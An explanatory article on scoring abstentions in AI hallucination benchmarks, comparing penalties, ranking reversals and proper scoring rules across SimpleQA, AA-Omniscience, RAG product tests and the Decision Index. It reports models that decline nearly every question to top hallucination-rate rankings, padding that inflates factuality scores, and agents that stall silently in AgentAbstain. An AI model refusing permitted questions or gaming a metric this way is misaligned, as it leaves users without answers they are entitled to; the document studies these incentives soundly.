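Core works between the splitting and checking steps. A language model trained to recognise implication compares the claims in pairs, and Core never keeps two claims if one implies the other. Among the sets that satisfy this rule, it chooses the one with the highest total informativeness. Each claim $c$ gets the weight:

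$$w(c)=\min_{h}\,\bigl[-\log p(c\mid h)\bigr]$$

Here $h$ runs over a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and $p(c\mid h)$ is the estimated probability of the claim given that statement. A claim that is almost certainly true of anyone gets a weight near zero, and Core discards claims that the list already implies. Of the four Longwood House claims, Core should keep only the last and most specific. That would raise the error rate from 25% to 100%.

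The evidence that Core keeps padding from raising scores is good. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into ordinary biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted versions scored higher than the clean originals on plain FActScore, but never with Core.

On ordinary text the effect is usually smaller. *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core to the output of several splitters and found that most scores moved by no more than two percent, and one by almost four. Core also reduced the differences in claim count between splitters, leaving averages of 19 to 25 claims. On medical questions, however, it lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with Core should not be compared with scores without it.

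## What should "I don't know" count for in short-answer tests?

Short-answer tests avoid the splitting problem because graders mark each reply as a whole. But a model can reply "I don't know", and the tester has to decide how to score that reply.

Whether "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

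### The value hidden in each score

Every score gives an abstention some value, even if nobody chose it. On a scale where a wrong answer is worth 0 and a right answer is worth 1, that value is the improvement in the score from changing one wrong answer into an abstention, divided by the improvement from changing it into a right answer. If the first improvement is half the second, an abstention is worth 0.5.

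The table does this for the imaginary model from earlier, which gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are right.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Value of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50% | 0 |
| F-score | 2 × right ÷ (all questions + attempts) | 59% | 0.29 |
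| Net score, penalty 1 | right − wrong | 30 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answers per attempt | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 29% | 0.71 |
| Net score, penalty 4 | right − 4 × wrong | −30 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answers per question | wrong ÷ all questions | 20% | 1 |
| Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (all questions − right) | 40% | 1.67 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out three of these values. An abstention counts as a wrong answer under accuracy, as a right answer under wrong answers per question, and as halfway between them under the difference between the two scores. For a net score with any error penalty λ, the value is λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is also the confidence above which guessing raises a model's expected score. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) calls the choice of value a decision about leaderboard design,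 because it sets how much error the tester will tolerate to avoid abstentions.

For the two rates that don't divide by all questions, the value of an abstention depends on the model. The rate of wrong answers per attempt ignores abstentions, so an abstention is worth as much as the model's average attempt. The imaginary model is right on 71% of its attempts, so each of its abstentions is worth 0.71.

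Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate can rise when a model gets more questions right. Suppose the imaginary model learns the answer to one of the 30 questions it had skipped. It still gives 20 wrong answers, but the number of questions it didn't get right falls from 50 to 49, so its rate rises from 40% to 40.8%. The rate makes sense as a description of what a model does when it lacks the answer, but using it to rank which model to trust can penalise a model for knowing more.

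### AA-Omniscience at its launch

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind that rate. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, written from authoritative sources by an automated system built on GPT-5. The models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to admit when they do not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", but it doesn't specify how much better.

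Another language model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that expresses uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted. Hedged guesses can also count as not attempted, as in one of the grader's worked examples, where a model wrote that it did not know who proposed a thought experiment, then named two candidates, one of them right.

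Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the shares of questions a model gets right, partially right and wrong, and the share it does not attempt. The three published measures are:

$$\text{accuracy}=c\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad \text{net score}=100\,(c-i)$$

A partially correct answer counts the same as an abstention in all three. Since the four shares add up to 1, the share of wrong answers is the hallucination rate times (1 − accuracy). For GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, that is 0.81 × 0.61, or about 49%. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, it is 0.26 × 0.84, or about 22%.

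The next table applies three penalties to four models from the launch results and to an imaginary model that never answers. It doesn't count partially correct answers as attempts. The figure for Claude 4.1 Opus's wrong answers is calculated from its accuracy and net score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong per attempt | Net, penalty 0.5 | Net, penalty 1 | Net, penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
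| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% | 20 | 5 | −89 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% | 19 | 0 | −117 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% | 14 | −10 | −159 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% | 5 | −6 | −71 |
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku beats GPT-5 easily on hallucination rate and by a few points on the published net score, which uses a penalty of 1. But GPT-5 gets more than twice as many questions right. It also has a slightly lower error rate per attempt, though rounding in the published figures or the treatment of partial answers could close that gap. The lowest attempt rate of any model was 42%, almost certainly Haiku's. If that figure includes partial answers, about 52% of Haiku's attempts were wrong. GPT-5's error rate, counted the same way, would depend on how many partial answers it gave.

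### The penalty at which two models cross

For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gives 23 more right answers than Haiku and about 28 more wrong ones. They tie at the penalty that makes those differences cancel:

$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{c_{\text{GPT-5}}-c_{\text{Haiku}}}{i_{\text{GPT-5}}-i_{\text{Haiku}}}=\frac{0.39-0.16}{0.494-0.218}\approx 0.83$$

GPT-5 scores higher than Haiku if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.83 times the credit for a right one; otherwise Haiku leads. Because the published percentages are rounded, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.91, which is still below the penalty of 1 that Artificial Analysis uses.

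At the penalty where the two models' scores are equal, both score about −2, so a model that never answered would beat them with a score of zero. Haiku's score falls below zero at a penalty of about 0.73, and GPT-5's at about 0.79. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at launch, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining on every question would have ranked fourth. They suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5, which would put all four models in the table above zero and GPT-5 back ahead of Haiku.

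By the same calculation, the SimpleQA pair tie at a penalty of 2 ÷ 49, or 0.041, and o4-mini leads only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below that. Nearly anyone who minds errors at all would therefore prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini to o4-mini, but reasonable people could choose different penalties and so disagree about GPT-5 and Haiku.

In August 2026, Che, Yuan and colleagues rescored published results from four groups of models in this way (*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*). They found eight pairs of models that swap places at penalties below 2.3. They single out two swaps as informative, at penalties of 0.041 and 0.834, which match the two pairs above. They conclude that fixing one penalty for a leaderboard means choosing one of several rankings, all of which occur within an ordinary range of stakes.

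A positive penalty for wrong answers can reverse two models' ranking only if one model is both right more often and wrong more often than the other, as models that rarely abstain tend to be. Che and colleagues overstate the case when they write that reversals "are guaranteed" because two score lines with different slopes must meet somewhere. If one model gets more questions right and fewer wrong, the lines meet at a negative penalty, which would reward errors. Grok 4 had the same accuracy as GPT-5 and fewer wrong answers, so no positive penalty puts GPT-5 ahead.

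### Abstaining more or abstaining better

A model that abstains more does not necessarily choose better when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first is wrong on 0.05% of all questions and the second on 8%. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. (As they stand, the second has the better net score unless a wrong answer costs more than about 8.4 right ones.)

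They also note that withholding answers at random lowers the number of errors without improving a single decision. This makes Haiku's lead in the launch figures less impressive. Discarding GPT-5's answers at random until it attempted as few questions as Haiku would leave it with about 16.7% right and 21.1% wrong. Its net score would be roughly −4 and its hallucination rate 25%, compared with −6 and 26% for Haiku. Rounding could reverse such small differences, but random refusals would at least bring GPT-5 roughly level on both of the measures where Haiku beats it.

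This doesn't mean that Haiku abstains at random. It knows less than GPT-5. It got 42% of the questions it attempted right, and its rate would presumably be well below that if it had to answer every question. Zhang and colleagues separate how well a model answers from how well it picks which answers to withhold. To compare models on the second ability, they recommend adjusting the models to answer the same share of questions. On three models and three sets of questions, they compared a method that trains a model to abstain with a separate filter that hides low-confidence answers. With each method, about 84% of the withheld answers were to questions the original model had got wrong.

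*The Missing "I Don't Know"* defends the simpler approach of ranking models by average score. If the models are fixed and the tester has settled on a penalty, this ranking is valid without first matching the number of answers. A matched comparison instead measures how well a model ranks its own confidence. The argument seems right for someone choosing between two finished products, but it is less convincing for a buyer who can add a confidence filter, since filtering may change which model is better.

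*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks models for about 200 words on a randomly chosen person, place or thing, including three specified facts. Each correct fact earns one point, an abstention earns one of the possible three points, and a reply that appears to describe the wrong thing altogether earns nothing. The results include a nearly ideal matched pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models that described the right subject equally often.

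| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Described the right subject | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Described the wrong subject | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Weighted accuracy | 28.9% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy without credit for abstaining (calculated) | about 18% | about 19% |

Llama's nine-point lead comes entirely from the credit for abstaining. Whether the lead is justified depends on how much harm a fluent description of the wrong person does. Llama is surely better for most users, because Gemma invents a subject nearly twice as often without supplying more correct facts.

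The same credit is too generous to models that often decline to answer. A model that declined every question would score 33%, higher than six of the 25 models that Robertson and colleagues tested. GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, declined 56% of the questions, which earned it about 19 of its 29 points. Robertson and colleagues warn that declining this often makes a model much less useful, and would like it to tell users where to look instead.

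### A very small model at the top

By mid-2026, a model that almost never answered had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, at 1%. OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source AI group, had released the model, MiniCPM5-1B, in May. It has one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is small enough to run on a phone. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B* (2026) reports that it declined the vast majority of AA-Omniscience questions and had a net score of −1. Models of similar size, which usually guess, scored between −70 and −89.

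A net score of −1 and a hallucination rate of 1% together imply that MiniCPM5-1B got no more than about 1% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis calls its abstaining the more honest posture, and it is better than inventing answers. But on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user asked whether its first place on the list was a mistake and suggested that the model might be almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB replied that many of the questions were beyond a model of that size, that frequent refusals could produce such a result, and that readers should also look at accuracy and the answer rate. OpenBMB had not advertised the result for that reason.

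Its larger successor, MiniCPM5-2B, is a less extreme case. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the model attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of all questions right and had a net score of −12, so it got about 20% wrong. Qwen3.5 9B, which has more than three times as many parameters, got 16% right but had a net score of −53, so it got about 69% wrong. Qwen would lead only if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost less than about 0.16 points, so the case for the model that abstains more is strong.

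The leaders have changed several times since the launch:

| Board | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5, 43 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| Before the October revision | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| Version 1.1, autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

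Three of the four boards have a different leader for each measure. The first row comes from Artificial Analysis' board before MiniCPM5-1B was added, and the third from the last results on the original questions, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. For version 1.1, launched on 27 October, the company removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. The test now has 3,000 questions, and scores on it are two points lower on average. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with a net score of 48, but Gemini 4 Carbon has since overtaken it.

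Figures from Artificial Analysis imply that the order of the three current leaders depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has 68% right and a net score of 46, which implies about 22% wrong. It overtakes Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 of the credit for a right one. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% but is not among the top three on net score, so it can have got at most about 49% right. It would overtake Carbon only if the penalty were several times the credit for a right answer, probably four or more.

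Each of the three is a defensible choice for some users, which was hardly true of MiniCPM5-1B. Always answering "I don't know" would still give the best hallucination rate, but it has become a much worse strategy by net score, because the best models now score far above the zero it earns.

Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, limits this problem but doesn't remove it. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience supplies 15 of the Index's 100 points, ten for accuracy and five for one minus the hallucination rate. A model that never answered would get five of those 15 points, while GPT-5, on its launch figures, would get 4.9.

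The five points can also cancel the reward for knowledge. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously skipped. It would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 71%. The balance depends on rounding, but its score would stay roughly the same. Gemini 4 Carbon, which makes far fewer errors, would keep most of the gain.

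### A penalty of four for products that search documents

A business that buys a tool to search its own documents may want a harsher penalty for wrong answers. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three such products on 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, asking each question three times. They gave every product the same 1,000 documents and deducted four points for each wrong answer. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products.

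For 18 of the questions, the documents turned out not to contain the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues kept these questions to catch products that answer anyway. Any answer loses four points, even a true one, because the product must have taken it from somewhere other than the documents. In the terms used earlier, a true answer to one of these questions is factual but not faithful.

| Product | Right | Abstained | Trap questions answered | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 4 | Score, penalty 9 |
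|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98% | 91.6 | 79.3 | 58.8 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22% | 92.5 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 17% | 84.0 | 76.7 | 64.5 |

Gemini ranks first on accuracy, second at a penalty of 4, and last at a penalty of 9. It falls behind CustomGPT.ai at a penalty of about 5.6. The products got 97% to 98% of their attempted answers right, so the differences between them come mainly from when they declined to answer. OpenAI's lead over Gemini at a penalty of 4 narrowly misses the study's threshold for statistical significance, and the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could easily be due to chance.

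Do Rosario and colleagues stress that OpenAI's product leads at every penalty they tried, from 1 to 9. That result depends partly on their decision to count true but unsupported answers to the trap questions as errors. Gemini gave 33 such answers across the three rounds. If those counted as right, Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1, by about 93.8 to 92.9, and the two would be nearly tied at 2. OpenAI would still lead at 4, but by about 2 points instead of 7.

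The instructions also differed. The researchers told Gemini and OpenAI's products to decline when the documents had no answer, but they could not give that instruction to CustomGPT.ai's system, which abstained most often anyway. The comparison therefore reflects both the products and their prompts. AA-Omniscience has a milder version of the same problem, since a different instruction about abstaining would probably change how often each model answers.

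### When saying nothing counts as a failure

Some testers give no credit for silence. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from actions they should not take, and it counts a refusal, a question or a warning as abstaining. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took none of the critical actions but never said why. The benchmark counts those runs as failures because stopping without explanation gives the user nothing to act on.

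Giving silent runs half credit barely changes the order of the 17 models. The rank correlation with the original order is 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Full credit lowers the correlation to 0.81 and raises the score of Kimi K2.5, which stalled silently in 37.6% of these runs, by 24 points. Giving silent runs no credit is sensible if the user is waiting for a reply, but it also gives an agent that quietly avoided deleting a file the same mark as one that deleted it.

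NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, takes a similar approach in its audits of chatbots. It asks them about false claims circulating in the news and sorts the replies into those that debunk the claim, those that repeat it and those that give no real answer. Its failure rate adds the last two together, so a non-response earns no credit, just as under plain accuracy.

That choice reverses the trend in its own figures. In August 2024, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims in 18% of replies and gave no real answer in 31%. A year later, they repeated the false claims in 35% of replies and always gave an answer. The rate of false information nearly doubled, while the failure rate, which counts both, fell from 49% to 35%.

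## What do scoring rules reward a model for saying?

A penalty for wrong answers sets how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the average score from answering is:

$$p-\lambda(1-p)=(1+\lambda)p-\lambda$$

Answering beats abstaining only when this is above zero, which means:

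$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so every guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 4 to 80%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

Taken together, a model's answers score above zero, the score for never answering, exactly when the share that are right exceeds the same threshold, λ ÷ (1 + λ). *The Missing "I Don't Know"* uses this to defend leaderboards on which a model that never answers would come first. If no model clears the threshold, never answering is the best policy at that penalty, and scoring at several penalties shows at which ones each model is worth consulting. OpenAI's older o1-preview, for instance, got 47% of its attempts right on SimpleQA, so it beats never answering only at penalties below about 0.89.

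If a right answer scores more than an abstention, and an abstention scores at least as much as a wrong answer, the three scores reduce to a single confidence threshold, above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. That threshold depends only on the relative spacing of the scores.

### Chow's reject option and marking for guessing

The threshold rule is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. In the usual version, a mistake carries a penalty of 1, a rejection carries a penalty of $c$ and a correct classification carries none, so the system should classify only when its confidence exceeds $1-c$. A rejection penalty of 0.2 gives a threshold of 80%.

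The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at a rejection cost of 0.2, confidences of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose a system is *calibrated*, meaning it is right as often as its confidence implies. If raising the threshold from 80% to 81% makes it withhold 100 more answers, about 20 of those would have been wrong. A tester therefore wouldn't need to mark the withheld answers to estimate how many errors a stricter threshold prevents.

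Examiners use a similar rule called formula scoring, which subtracts a fraction of the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. On a multiple-choice test with five options, each wrong answer usually loses a quarter of a point. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 20%, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. A candidate who can rule out even one option therefore does better on average by guessing. Frary, in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes the corresponding instruction to candidates, which is to leave a question blank only if the answer would be a sheer guess among all the options. These exam deductions are much smaller than the penalties of 1 or 4 points that AI testers use.

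Exams also have a different purpose, which is to estimate how much a candidate knows. In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) rejected the assumption that candidates either know an answer or guess at random, calling it implausible. He found formula scoring clearly better than counting right answers under a different assumption. But a model described by the Paris School of Economics implies that the best mark for a blank on a long test is negative, because ability is easier to estimate when everyone answers.

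That is a reasonable argument for plain accuracy on a benchmark with thousands of questions, if the only aim is to find out what models know. It no longer holds once developers use the same score to decide which model to release, because they then select for guessing as well as knowledge.

### Putting the penalty in the question

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, proposed adding a *confidence target*, $t$, to each question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, while a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the threshold rule run backwards, with the tester choosing the threshold and calculating the penalty from it. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives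 3.)

Kalai and his co-authors wanted these targets in mainstream benchmarks, including programming tests, not just in specialist hallucination tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some credit, but its instructions seemed to rate an unhelpful reply below a fair one with factual errors.

The argument for stating the confidence target in the question is that a model otherwise has no information about how much caution the tester wants. A cautious model will score well when the penalty for wrong answers is high and badly when it is low, so no imperfect model is best at every penalty. If the question states the target, one model can in principle be best at every penalty by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below the target.

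*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of the idea on four models, using the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered with and without a safeguard that has it answer twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell below gives the score without the safeguard, then with it. Net scores use a penalty of 1.

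| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy when the question doesn't state the scoring rule, so a developer who cares about accuracy rankings has a reason to leave it out. It raises every score when the question does state the rule, and Kalai and colleagues take this as support for their proposal.

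The support is weaker than it looks. For the accuracy test with a stated rule, the researchers replaced the safeguard with a step that picks the better of the two answers, so that column provides no evidence about abstaining. At a penalty of 1, the safeguard helps whether or not the question mentions the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to make the safeguard worthwhile.

Stating the scoring rule in the question raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 without any safeguard. Accuracy also depends on how willing a model is to guess. Opus 4.5 got 37% right when the question gave no rule and 46% when told that only correct answers earn credit.

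An instruction to guess reverses the accuracy ranking of two small OpenAI models. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's additional answers were right, against 43% of those it had given without the instruction, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

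An obvious objection to stating a confidence target in the question is that real users hardly ever do so. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ordinary format has this advantage. To measure how often the products abstain as sold, do Rosario and colleagues left their penalty of 4 out of the questions. Both kinds of test seem worth having, since an unstated penalty shows how cautious a model is by default and a stated one shows whether it can adjust.

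Another objection is that any target is arbitrary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* replies that even a random target is fair if every model can read it. That is a good answer for a leaderboard, but it won't help a hospital choose a target.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* considers the objection that benchmark reform is unnecessary because developers have already taught models to abstain more without changing the main benchmarks. It replies that training models to reason has made them worse at abstaining, citing a study that found an average decline of 24% across 20 datasets. But that average comes from only two pairs of models. More recent results favour the objection, since Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to only about 5% of AA-Omniscience questions. However, AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, so Carbon's result may be evidence that penalties work.

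### Five claims about a museum

Short-answer questions leave a model only two choices, to answer or abstain. In a longer reply, it also has to choose how much to say. Suppose a user asks about a small museum, and the model could state five things:

- the town it is in (95% likely to be right)
- the year it opened (90%)
- its founder (80%)
- its architect (60%)
- its annual number of visitors (40%)

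Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate and the errors are independent. The table shows how the average score changes as the model adds claims in that order.

| The reply states | Precision | Chance of any error | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 4 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Town | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 32% |
| + year | 92.5% | 14.5% | 1.70 | 1.25 | 53% |
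| + founder | 88.3% | 31.6% | 2.30 | 1.25 | 66% |
| + architect | 81.3% | 59.0% | 2.50 | 0.25 | 72% |
| + visitors | 73.0% | 83.6% | 2.30 | −1.75 | 73% |
| Best reply | Town only | Nothing | First four | First two, with or without the founder | All five |

The model knows the same things in every row, yet the best reply ranges from nothing to all five claims.

The net score is a sum, so the model can consider each claim separately. Each claim adds $(1+\lambda)p-\lambda$ points on average. Naming the architect adds 0.2 points at a penalty of 1 and loses 1 point at a penalty of 4. Naming the founder adds nothing at a penalty of 4, because that claim is exactly at the 80% threshold. Correlated errors would not change these averages.

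Precision is the share of a reply's claims that are correct, so adding a claim raises expected precision only if it is more reliable than the average of the claims already there. If the year is 90% likely to be correct, adding it to a reply that gives only the town lowers expected precision from 95% to 92.5%. Adding it to a reply that names only the founder raises expected precision from 80% to 85%. Scoring by precision therefore rewards a model for stopping after one very safe claim.

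F1@5 is also a ratio, but it penalises short replies, so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's probability of being true is more than half the current score. After four claims the score is 72%, so the threshold is 36%. The visitor figure is above that threshold, even though it is more likely to be false than true.

A count of replies with any error gives no credit for true claims, so adding even a claim that is 99% certain makes the expected result worse. How much worse a doubtful claim makes it depends on the rest of the reply. Naming the architect would add 40 percentage points to the chance of an error if it were the only claim, but it adds only 27 after the town, year and founder, because nearly a third of those replies already contain a mistake. This count therefore discourages even a safe model from answering, but barely discourages another guess in a reply that is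 probably already wrong.

A tester who wants fully correct replies could instead award one point per claim, but only when every claim in the reply is right. The best museum reply would then give the town, year and founder, for an average of about 2.05 points. Adding the architect would lower that to 1.64. This rule might suit someone who plans to forward the reply unchecked, since it rewards giving more information as well as avoiding errors.

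### Stating a probability

A model could state how likely each claim is to be true and let readers decide which claims to rely on, instead of deciding for them by withholding every claim below 80%. Testers would then need a score that does not reward the model for overstating or understating its confidence.

A *proper scoring rule* scores stated probabilities so that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its true belief. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. The best-known example uses the *Brier score*, $(r-y)^2$, where $r$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower Brier score is better, so subtracting it from 1 gives a score to maximise.

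To prove that this is strictly proper, let $q$ be the probability the model actually believes. It then expects a score of:

$$q\left[1-(1-r)^2\right]+(1-q)\left[1-r^2\right]=1-q(1-q)-(r-q)^2$$

The term $q(1-q)$ comes from the model's uncertainty and doesn't depend on what it reports. The last term is zero when $r=q$ and lowers the score for any other report. The model assigns its answer about the architect a 60% probability of being right, so an honest report of 60% earns 0.76 on average. Reporting 90% earns 0.67, and reporting certainty earns 0.60.

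Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the tester awards $1-|r-y|$, where $|r-y|$ is the distance between the report and the truth. Reporting 60% for the architect would earn 0.52 on average, while claiming certainty would earn 0.60, so the model does better by overstating its confidence.

If the model reports its probabilities honestly, readers with different needs can use the same museum reply. A reader who considers a false claim as bad as a true one is good would use every claim above 50%, which means the first four. A reader who considers a false claim nine times as bad would use only the town and be indifferent about the year. If the model had deleted every claim below 80%, the first reader would not have seen the architect's name.

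But a model can report its confidence honestly and still know very little. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly and still be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0% confidence to each answer. That model would also get a perfect Brier score. Che and colleagues show that when an honest model is right less than half the time, becoming slightly more accurate makes its expected Brier score worse. The best expected score is 0.09 at 10% accuracy and 0.21 at 30%.

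Their remedy is to add a reward for being correct. They recommend training a model to answer every question and report its confidence, then applying a confidence threshold only once the model is in use. This is partly because training directly on error penalties can make a model refuse every question. In their experiments on a small model, the remedy raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and improved the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22.

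### The Decision Index

A prominent current ranking combines correctness and confidence in this way. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 2 of its Decision Index, which tests models on tasks such as choosing among options and extracting facts from documents. Businesses typically act on such a model's answer if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise pass the question to a person or a stronger model. For each question, the *Decision Score* is:

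$$50\left(1+c-(p-c)^2\right)$$

Here $p$ is the model's confidence in its chosen answer, and $c$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over a whole test, this equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

Artificial Analysis describes the score as the average payoff across all confidence thresholds. The threshold rule explains why. Suppose a user with threshold $t$ gets 1 for acting on a right answer, 0 for acting on a wrong one and $t$ for passing the question on. The user acts only when $p$ is above $t$. Averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives:

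$$\int_0^p c\,dt+\int_p^1 t\,dt=pc+\frac{1-p^2}{2}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+c-(p-c)^2\right)$$

Multiplying by 100 gives the Decision Score.

As the company says, the score doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold, but it does depend on giving all thresholds equal weight. Half the weight falls on thresholds below 50%, where a wrong answer loses fewer points than a right one gains. Only a tenth falls on thresholds above 90%, which probably matter most for a medical or legal product.

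Including confidence in the score changes the order of some models. GLiDE v1.2 leads Drex Max v1.1 by 60 to 58 on accuracy, but Drex Max is slightly ahead on the Index, though both round to 73.

AA-Paperclip, which makes up 30% of the Index, has 15 questions about each of 1,500 documents. A model gets credit for a document only if it answers all 15 correctly.

| Model | Documents passed | Brier score | Decision Score (calculated) | Brier score if it always reported its average accuracy (calculated) |
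|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef | 36% | 0.27 | 54.5 | 0.23 |
| Celeris-1.1 Decision | 24% | 0.15 | 54.5 | 0.18 |

Clef passes 50% more documents than Celeris, but loses its lead because its confidence is so unreliable. It would have scored better by reporting 36% confidence for every document. Celeris's confidence, by contrast, helps separate the documents it gets right from those it gets wrong.

Clef and Celeris have the same average score over all thresholds, but they suit different buyers. Clef is better for someone who will act on every answer, so Celeris must be better for some users who act only on confident answers. A buyer who knows their own threshold would learn more from the score at that threshold than from the average.

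An all-or-nothing count is reasonable when every model has to answer the same questions, as with the 15 in AA-Paperclip, because no model can improve its result by saying less. Drex Max gets 97% of answers right and passes 63% of documents, which is what independent errors would produce. The test also assumes independence when it calculates a model's confidence in a document by multiplying the model's probabilities for the 15 answers. If a model's errors cluster in a few difficult documents, the product will understate its chance of getting a whole document right.

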